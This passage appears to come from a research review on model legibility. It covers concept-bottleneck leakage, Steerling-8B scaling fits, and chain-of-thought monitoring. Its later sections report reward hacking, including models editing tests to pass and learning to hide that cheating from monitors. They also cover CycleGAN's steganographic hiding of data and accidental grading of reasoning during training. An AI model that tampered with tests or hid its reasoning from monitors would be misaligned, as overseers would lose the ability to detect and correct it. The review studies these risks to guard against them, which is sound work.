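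| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) |

By these figures, ten times more compute would reduce an autoregressive model's loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions would be about 11% and 15%.

The improvement with scale looks steeper than it is because Guide Labs used the same concept library at every size, and a small transformer can't make good use of a library that large. The smallest transformer had 9.2 million parameters and its concept module had about 74 million, or 89% of the total. The smallest models therefore use much of their compute on the module and end up with a poor loss. In Steerling-8B the module's share is 4%, and the team expects it to fall below 1% in the largest models. Madsen and colleagues say that the true long-run rate of improvement is probably lower, so the results don't show that readable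 models improve faster. The module's shrinking share could also hide a separate performance penalty that grows with model size, because the experiment measures only the combined effect of the two.

A second fit has a similar problem. It treats model size and amount of text separately:

loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. This α is different from the one in the table. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. Adding the module lowered the estimate of L∞ from 1.86 to 1.19 for autoregressive models and from 2.66 to 1.94 for diffusion models. A concept module can't make the text more predictable, so at least part of this drop probably comes from the fitting. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.14 to 2.47 for diffusion models with the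 module.

Madsen and colleagues describe the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest budget they list is about 17 times the smallest for models without the module and 31 times for models with it. The range exceeds a factor of a thousand only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no counterpart without the module.

All four legibility measures improved with compute in both families. The team fitted each one with a curve that approaches a limit:

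measure = e ± A/C^β

The limit is e, and the sign depends on whether higher or lower values are better. These curves explained only 49–75% of the variation between individual models. Curves that treated model size and amount of text separately explained 62–94%, which means that much of the variation left unexplained by the first curves was systematic.

The separate curves also show that concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, alignment improved mainly with the amount of text, and contribution depended on both. A wider hidden state has more room for directions that barely overlap, which may help larger models keep named and unnamed concepts apart. Each concept appears in more contexts in a larger body of text, which may explain the effect on alignment. A company that trained a small model on more text, perhaps to reduce running costs, would therefore gain mostly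 in alignment.

### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen and colleagues tested their fitted curves on Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment. The curve with a separate L∞ predicted a loss of 2.61, and a plain power law predicted about 2.25. The measured loss was 2.72. The first prediction is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, which suggests that developers could use small trials to plan a large readable model.

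The match does not show how much the module lowered performance at this size, because there is no version of Steerling-8B without the module to compare it with. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was about a tenth below that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those models also differed in data and design.

The predictions for the legibility measures were less consistent:

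| Measure | Better | Predicted from compute alone | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The exact match for concept loss is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team tested its labelling model, an average passage received about eight of the 33,732 labels. At that rate, a module that gave every concept the same tiny probability regardless of the text would also have a loss of about 0.002. Steerling-8B's loss therefore doesn't show how well it recognizes concepts, although the downward trend among the smaller models is still informative.

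Madsen and colleagues emphasize that the model's independence loss was better than predicted, but this is true of only one of the two predictions. The measured loss was two and a half times the other prediction, which came from a curve based on size and text. That curve had fitted the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation against 75%.

Independence loss also depends on how training ends, and a change of method at that stage can affect it as much as a large increase in scale. In a last phase, the team lowered the learning rate, stopped substituting labels and kept only the strongest concepts. This reduced the small diffusion models' independence loss from 30–80 to 5–20. Steerling-8B went through a similar phase, but it also used a revised version of the loss, which may have improved its result relative to the small models.

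Contribution was between its two predicted values. According to the curve based on compute alone, the leftover term's share should have dropped from about 18% at the largest budget in the experiment to 8.5% in Steerling-8B. The measured share was 12.4%, so the concepts accounted for more of the prediction as the model grew, but their share rose more slowly than the curve predicted.

The two curves also give different predictions for larger models. On the curve based on compute alone, contribution rises towards 1 and reaches about 0.95 for a model with 100 times Steerling's compute. On the curve based on size and text, it levels off at about 0.86, with a 90% interval from 0.85 to 0.88 that includes Steerling's own value. For alignment, the compute curve levels off at 3.92, while the other rises towards the maximum of 5. Several of these limits equal the maximum possible score because the small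 models' results did not flatten enough to locate a plateau, and Madsen and colleagues advise treating them as bounds on where improvement will stop.

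## The view that an unlabelled channel is needed and can be kept harmless

Steerling-8B has about 135,000 concepts, but about an eighth of each prediction comes from the leftover term. Some researchers expect a gap like this in any capable model, because no list of human concepts contains everything a task requires. They think the missing information will reach the prediction anyway, either through its own channel or hidden in the values of the named concepts. If so, developers would do better to control where that information goes than to try to keep it out.

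Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers with concept bottlenecks, which researchers can retrain with more or fewer concepts to see what changes.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts of a concept bottleneck model: g, which turns an input x into concept values, and f, which turns those values into an answer. The prediction is f(g(x)).

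In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to predict the answer from the correct concept labels. The two parts work together only after training ends. Sequential training produces g in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions instead of the correct labels. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

answer loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ prioritizes the answer over the concepts. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network, and training does not push it to represent the concepts.

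On knee x-rays, all three methods did at least as well as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested them on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The independent model misidentified 24.0% of the birds, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy because it adjusts the concept values to reduce errors in the final answer. This adjustment can also make the values carry information that their names don't suggest.

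### How a concept value leaks

Suppose two bird species both have stripes, and a model gives "striped" a value of 0.7 for the first species and 0.9 for the second. A person would read both values as "yes", but the next layer can still distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.8. If a birdwatcher confirms the stripes by setting the value to 1, that difference disappears, and the model's prediction gets worse even though the birdwatcher was right.

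Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount, in bits, that knowing A reveals about B. Let Cᵢ be the correct label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the value the model computes for it, and Y the answer. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and it leaks information about another concept j if

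I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

If the two striped species are equally common and there are no others, the correct label for "striped" is always "yes" and reveals 0 bits about the species. The model's value for "striped" reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. If only the second species has a hooked beak, the value also reveals 1 bit about "hooked beak", so the model has both kinds of leakage. Real concept values vary continuously, and researchers can only estimate these quantities or look for indirect signs of them.

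In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found such a sign by training the knee x-ray model with one concept at a time. A single clinical variable carries little information about the overall arthritis grade, so a model restricted to one should predict the grade poorly. The table gives the typical error in the grade (root mean square error). The last row is for a predictor given the correct concept labels and no x-ray.

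| Training method | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Correct labels only | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so it graded the knee mostly from information other than the concept itself. The other two models performed close to the level that the correct labels allow. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that makes a bottleneck work as intended.

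Sequential training can also leak, even though g finishes learning the concepts before the task is introduced. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct concept labels were therefore always "no", so a classifier that used only those labels would be right half the time, but the sequential model was right 69% of the time.

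Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) explain this geometrically in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept predictor draws a boundary through the space of possible images, and the probability it outputs depends on an image's distance from that boundary. Handwritten 1s and 8s might lie at different distances from the boundary for "is a 4", although neither is a 4. The second part of the model can learn to use those distances even if nothing in training rewarded the first part for encoding them.

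Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated properties were present, but the model had named concepts for only two. When only one of those two is present, the third decides the answer, so someone who knew only the two correct labels would have to guess. This limits the AUC, the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, to 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two named values also predicted the missing property, with an AUC of about 0.75.

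The researchers then added a third, unlabelled value, but it didn't reliably absorb the missing property and keep it out of the named concepts. Its AUC for that property was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, and it sometimes carried information about the named properties instead. An unlabelled channel therefore needs further training pressure to make it carry only what the named concepts lack.

### What the remedies cost

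The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to 0 for no or 1 for yes before the second part of the model receives it. In the bird example, 0.7 and 0.9 would both become 1. Researchers call the rounded values hard and the unrounded probabilities soft. Lockhart and colleagues tested rounding on artificial data in which the concept did not help predict the answer. Soft values gave 86% accuracy, which could only come from leakage, and hard values gave 50%.

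Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. In another of their datasets, one class consisted of cases where the concept was impossible to determine, so the model's uncertainty was a good clue to the class. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% with soft values to 52% with hard ones. Lockhart and colleagues raised it to 95% by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded values. On a dataset with milder uncertainty, however, the same method reached only 60%, compared with 49% for ordinary hard values.

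Hard values can leak too if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible patterns of answers, so even meaningless questions can narrow down which image the model has received. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leakage through irrelevant hard concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for hard bottlenecks. When models learned from shuffled concept labels, which should make the concepts useless, a hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance on two image benchmarks. A "label-free" bottleneck, which doesn't use human concept annotations, was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

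The second remedy is independent training. Because f isn't trained on g's predictions, it can't learn to exploit their quirks. However, Koh and colleagues measured lower accuracy with this method on birds. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy to the lack of communication between f and g during training.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to recover this accuracy while keeping hard values and separate training for the named concepts. They gave two reasons why such models are less accurate. One is that standard models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent, for example, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. They therefore had the model predict concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

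This model got all 112 attributes right for 81.4% of the bird photographs and named the species correctly for 81.7%. A soft joint model with λ = 0.01, the setting Koh and colleagues had used, named slightly more species correctly, 82.1%, but got every attribute right for only 0.1% of the photographs. Koh and colleagues had reported an average error of 3.1% per attribute, which amounts to three or four wrong attributes per photograph. When Havasi and colleagues supplied correct attributes to the soft joint models, the models' accuracy fell because each correction erased leaked information.

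The other reason is that the concept list may be incomplete. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a **side channel** of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. They used 100 for the birds and 20 for a second task, which was to predict a warning score from hospital patients' vital signs. They trained models on only some of the named concepts. With the side channel, the hard models matched the accuracy of soft joint models, so the channel seemed to supply the information that would otherwise have leaked.

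A user who must know every concept behind a prediction can turn the side channel off. The model then replaces the channel's actual values with the values that usually accompany the named concepts, and accuracy falls to that of a model without the channel. The difference also helps to estimate how complete the named concepts are:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

This score is the information that the named concepts C provide about the answer, divided by the information that C and the input X provide together. A score of 1 means that X adds no information about the answer to what C already provides.

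By the researchers' approximate timings, the full design took about 19 times as long to train as a soft model on the hospital records and between five and six times as long on the birds. Researchers disagree about whether it also made the models harder to correct. Koh and colleagues had warned that nobody can change one concept in isolation if information can bypass it, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* says side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. In Havasi and colleagues' own tests, corrections worked as well on the hospital task as in a model trained on every concept. On the birds, corrections were less effective only when the model had been trained on just one or two groups of related attributes.

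### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks research on concept models has been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. A classifier without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognize reptiles, however well it predicts everything else on its list. Developers rarely have a complete list, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept that a future task will need. Methods that generate concepts automatically don't solve the problem either, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. In these cases

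I(Y; X | C) > 0

which means that the input contains information about the answer that even perfect concept labels would miss. A leak-free model can't use that information, so it has to be less accurate than a model that can. If developers won't accept the loss, they have to let the information through.

A side channel is a form of leakage by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, whereas Havasi and colleagues present it as a solution to leakage. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because both approaches let extra information reach the answer and try to stop it from interfering with the named concepts.

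Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, that the correction leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where R stands for all the remainders together. They must contain everything about the answer that the input has and the concepts lack. The second condition, localization, is

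I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The part that a correction changes must add as much about the answer as the true concept would. In the bird example, the model could store "striped" as 1 for both species and put the difference between them in a separate number. A birdwatcher could then correct "striped" without erasing the difference.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. The developer sets every named concept to its correct value, leaves the unlabelled values as the model computed them, and penalizes errors in the final answer:

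L_int = average of −log P(correct answer | correct concepts, unlabelled values)

For a given set of unlabelled values, the lowest loss that the second part of the model could reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. Lowering the loss therefore means putting more of the missing information into R, which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections already affect only the named part, so it doesn't establish localization.

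For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks tending to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the correct value of "striped", using that value is simpler than encoding stripes again in the unlabelled channel. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra loss but no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with correct concept values. The neurons came to represent those concepts on their own, with an average AUC of about 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

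### The test with 22 concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. The model had 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 named values, which left plenty of room for a bypass. The experiment compared it with an independently trained model that had the same 22 concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga treats as leak-free.

The model with the unlabelled activations identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the leak-free model identified 47.6%. They predicted the named concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts improved the first model's answers, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the leak-free model with all 22 concepts corrected.

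Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models used the named concepts. In both, the last step multiplies each value by a weight for each species and adds up the results. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five concepts with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average overlap was 4.31 out of 5, which is not significantly different from the 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss, the model with unlabelled activations had an overlap of only 2.01.

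The 500 unlabelled activations could matter a great deal even when the overlap is high, because each could have a weight too small for the top five while together they contributed more than the named concepts. The gain in accuracy suggests that they matter a great deal, since the leak-free model's accuracy is roughly what the 22 concepts can achieve alone. The experiment is good evidence that a large unlabelled channel can coexist with named concepts that work as their names suggest, but it doesn't measure how much of each decision those concepts explain.

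The results were similar on four other datasets, including an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 attributes, but they depended on where the extra information was stored. In the animal test, the loss also made joint models with no separate channel more accurate than independent ones. The joint models' accuracy then dropped as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts, because the corrections overwrote the values that held the extra information. This favours putting that information in a separate channel.

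### Whether corrections are enough

A doctor who wants to fix a model's mistakes and a regulator who wants to rule out discrimination need different things from the model. Suppose a hospital's risk model has a named concept for "severe fever" and an unlabelled channel that carries the patient's insurance status. When the doctor corrects the model's value for "severe fever", the risk score responds as it should. It would respond the same way if the channel carried only harmless details of the patient's breathing, so the regulator can't learn from the correction whether insurance status affects the score.

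Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may pick up spurious or unfair patterns in this way, but treats it as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to answer it. The paper also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept list even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. That second claim depends on what needs explaining. A leak-free model with 22 concepts can't explain everything that makes a bird a sparrow rather than a finch. But its answer depends only on those 22 values, so an auditor can fully account for how it got from the concepts to the answer, even when the answer is wrong. For the regulator, this may be worth a large loss of accuracy.

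Havasi and colleagues' design lets the user include the side channel when accuracy matters most and turn it off when the explanation has to be complete. They also suggest inspecting the unnamed concepts and adding any that people can recognize to the named list. Inspection is more practical with 100 yes-or-no values than with 500 continuous ones. Neither option helps much if people can't recognize the important unnamed concepts and the model performs too poorly without them.

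### Why Guide Labs kept the leftover channel

Guide Labs kept the leftover term in Steerling because removing it reduced capability too much. Madsen and colleagues made this choice even though removing the term would have raised concept contribution to 1 by definition.

Steerling already had 101,196 unnamed concepts that could have carried the missing information, and increasing their number by two-thirds brought no measurable improvement. This may be because the unnamed concepts can represent less than their number suggests. To save memory, Guide Labs built all their directions from 256 shared ones, so together they span at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. Madsen and colleagues found that sharing directions this way didn't reduce capability and only slightly lowered concept contribution. Both results would follow if the leftover term picked up whatever the unnamed concepts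 could no longer represent.

Some of Steerling's training resembles the recipe for benign leakage. Replacing predicted concepts with correct labels has much the same effect as Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, and randomly dropping parts of the leftover term strengthens that effect. During the main training run, the leftover term's share of the prediction fell from about 38% to 15%.

The protection has gaps, however. The independence loss applies only to the named and unnamed concepts, so nothing directly prevents the leftover term from duplicating a named concept such as "football". The loss also measures only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right kind to measure, because Steerling's output scores are a linear function of its concepts. But two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. For example, if v is equally likely to be −1, 0 or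 1, v and v² have zero correlation. Mahinpei and colleagues found this weakness in an image model whose training had removed the correlations between its concepts. They could still predict each concept from the values meant for others.

Guide Labs made its decision after comparing models of about a billion parameters. A larger model might lose less by giving up the leftover term, or it might have learned more that the concept library can't express.

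## The view that legibility lasts until training rewards its loss

People can read a model's written reasoning without a concept list or a leftover channel. Some researchers expect it to stay readable as models grow, unless training rewards making it less so. On this view, the main risk comes from developers grading the reasoning itself. If a model's reasoning mentions cheating and the developer penalizes the mention, the model can score better by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

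Korbak and 40 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, set out a cautious version of this position in a 2025 paper. They argue that when the reward depends only on the final answer, training treats the written reasoning much like the network's internal activations, changing it only where that improves the answers. Because only the answers have to look helpful and harmless, the reasoning may contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag such cases.

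A model's reasoning includes steps it needs as working memory and remarks it doesn't need but tends to make anyway. A penalty could remove these remarks with little loss of performance. Without the written steps, the model would fail at a hard problem, but Korbak and colleagues warn that the text could still look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stayed hidden.

They advise developers to measure a model's monitorability and to consider going back to an earlier version if it drops during training. They don't ask for an absolute ban on grading the reasoning. If grading made a model much better aligned and reduced monitorability only slightly, they think developers might accept the loss.

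### When a monitor's verdict enters the reward

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the mix of good and bad behaviour left after such training depends on which is easier to learn and which earns more reward. Ease of learning and reward can favour different strategies.

Suppose a developer gives a coding model 1 point whenever its program passes the tests and subtracts 1 point whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. The model can do the work honestly or tamper with the tests. If it tampers, it can either say so in its reasoning (a visible shortcut) or give no sign of it (an unseen shortcut).

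| Strategy | Tests passed | Attempts flagged | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Visible shortcut | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Unseen shortcut | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, the visible shortcut earns the most, so the model learns to cheat openly. With the penalty, the unseen shortcut earns the most. But training can reinforce only what the model already does now and then. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each strategy's share of attempts is proportional to

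starting share × e^(reward × t)

where t is the amount of training. Suppose that when the developer introduces the penalty, the model takes the visible shortcut in 69.9% of attempts, works honestly in 30% and takes the unseen shortcut once in a thousand. The shares then change as follows:

| Strategy | t = 0 | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30.0% | 92.4% | 42.6% | 3.6% |
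| Visible shortcut | 69.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unseen shortcut | 0.1% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 96.4% |

Cheating falls from 70% of attempts to about 8%, then climbs to 96%. Meanwhile the monitor flags 68% of attempts at the start, 6% at t = 10 and 5% from then on. A developer who watched only the monitor would think cheating had nearly stopped.

The outcome depends on the numbers. If the tasks were easier and honest work passed 90% of the time, it would earn 0.85 and win no matter how long training lasted. Honest work would also win if a better monitor flagged the unseen shortcut in 40% of attempts, because the shortcut would then earn only 0.40. If the unseen shortcut started at one attempt in a million, it would still overtake honest work, but at about t = 42 instead of t = 19.

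How rare the unseen shortcut is at first probably depends on how well a model can control its reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little such control. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control.

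### How CycleGAN hid photographs in maps

This argument applies even to models that don't intend to hide anything. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, had no goals or plans, but it learned during training to store information where people couldn't see it.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. The training data did not pair each photograph with its map, so the system had to learn from two other signals. Two further networks judged whether the outputs looked like real maps and real photographs. The second signal was a round-trip loss:

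‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The loss is low if a photograph turned into a map and back comes out unchanged, and likewise for a map. Designers of such systems hope this will make F draw the roads and buildings in the right places, since G needs them to rebuild the photograph.

However, a photograph contains far more detail than a map. Suppose two photographs differ only in one roof, black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. The correct map is the same for both. If F draws that map both times, G has to produce the same roof both times, and its average error is 0.5 whatever shade it picks. If F makes the map for the white roof one grey level lighter, out of 256, G can produce the right roof each time and reduce the error to zero. The map still looks real, so the judging network barely penalizes it. Training therefore favours the faint signal, because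 it lowers the total loss.

Chu and colleagues saw this with a photograph the system had not seen in training, which showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the rebuilt photograph had every dot in place. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried. When they increased the contrast of the maps, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked blank.

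They then added noise to the maps to find where the information was. Fine-grained noise of about three grey levels, too faint for a person to notice, damaged the rebuilt photographs nearly as badly as far stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed them. Smoother noise did little harm, even though it affects the broad detail that people recognize as the map. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint signal, not the visible map.

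Chu and colleagues could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by slightly altering an unrelated map. G became more sensitive to such alterations during training, so smaller ones were enough. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing detail, and Havasi and colleagues later gave concept models a similar side channel.

A language model could learn to hide information in its reasoning in a similar way, because the same weights produce the reasoning and then use it, so training can change how it is written and how it is read together. But CycleGAN was trained to reproduce details that a map without hidden data could not contain, whereas a reasoning model can normally write down whatever it needs, though less freely if training penalizes certain content. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests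 that developers may have to intervene during training to keep reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it.

### OpenAI's March 2025 experiment

Baker and colleagues first showed that monitoring worked well when it had no influence on the reward. They monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model as it trained on programming tasks. The model discovered two ways to get past the tests without solving the problem, and both spread to nearly every task. It often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring, caught 95% of these cheats when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read the actions alone.

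Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. The model had to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. It had instructions not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed as submitted but failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This check didn't depend on the model's reasoning.

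A model rewarded only for passing the tests soon learned to edit them and said so. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. It produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In its reasoning, the second model discussed sensible ways to fix the code, but then it changed a test instead.

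The timing resembles the invented example. Baker and colleagues let each model try a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the model under pressure found more genuine solutions than the other model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the other model's rate stayed low. A developer could have stopped training at that point and kept a better model, but would have needed a reliable measure of cheating to know when to stop.

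Cheating was easier in this experiment than it would be in most real settings. The monitor read only the model's reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on that text in isolation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites Josh Levy's objection that this made concealment the easiest thing to learn, and that a monitor that also saw the edits might have pushed the model towards honest work. The cheats were also simple. A model can change a test without much thought, so it could cheat just as well without writing out a plan. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheats to be harder to carry out without a written plan, but they also expect more capable models to need less written reasoning.

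For the same reason, the result is better evidence that a model can omit its plan than that it can encode one. In general, a monitor can fail in either case. If a second monitor succeeds, the information was in the text and the first monitor couldn't read it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing or in a form that none of them can read.

Baker and colleagues recommend not applying strong optimization pressure to the reasoning, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax. Companies that don't want users to see unfiltered reasoning could show them a summary written by a separate model.

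### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI adopted a policy against grading written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally violated that policy. An automated search of past training runs found that graders, language models that score a model's work, had been able to see the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

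The safety organization Redwood Research assessed the evidence after seeing a draft of the disclosure. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI relied mainly on two findings. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

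These findings rule out a large effect, but both tests could have missed a narrow one. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentioned power-seeking goals in one in a thousand of those attempts, or 15 in a million overall, and the grader marked it down only then. The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in what the monitorability score measures. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

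Whether such a small signal could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which is a trade secret. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately rewarded changes in the reasoning, and all but one applied these rewards to more samples than were affected in the training of any released model. The properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, didn't change substantially, but rare admissions in the reasoning might be easier to remove. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models, and put the chance that training had suppressed signs of bad goals at perhaps 3%.

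The episode is consistent with the March 2025 result. In that experiment, every flagged attempt lost its reward. Here, graders could see the reasoning in a small share of attempts and had no instruction to punish what it revealed, as far as the public evidence shows. The lack of a clear effect is what one would expect from weak pressure, and it gives little indication of how much pressure would be safe.

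Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught it, and the chance of missing an 8% error in 100 samples is indeed only about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). But an earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

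Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training the answers changes both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading only the output can make reasoning look safer than the behaviour it accompanies. If this effect is large, a rule against grading the reasoning won't be enough to keep it legible.

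Legibility may also decline for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI found that stronger base models can solve more problems without written reasoning, and expects such reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. These findings count against a strong version of the view, in which reasoning stays readable unless developers penalize it.

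### The dispute over training on written reasoning

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the methods they use to find out how the model produced it, because training on those methods teaches the model to defeat them. Developers then lose the ability to notice misbehaviour when they most need it.

Using a test to choose between finished models is much safer than training on it, according to an argument by Matt MacDermott that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the chance that a surviving model is aligned is

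(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead puts the test into the loss, and training can easily find ways to pass it without fixing the problem, nearly every model passes. A passing model then still has about a 10% chance of being aligned.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* makes a related argument about models that conceal bad goals. Imagine that a training process would produce an aligned model 60% of the time, a misaligned model that the monitor can catch 30% of the time, and one that it can't catch 10% of the time. If training on the monitor's verdicts eliminates only the models it can catch, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of an undetectably misaligned one rises too, to 14%. To avoid that increase, training must also improve the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models by a factor of at least

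1 + (detectable share / aligned share) = 1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5

This factor grows the more often the monitor catches models from separate training runs, so frequent detections are a reason to be more cautious about training on them. Nobody yet has a good way to measure the improvement, because that would require other monitors with unrelated weaknesses.

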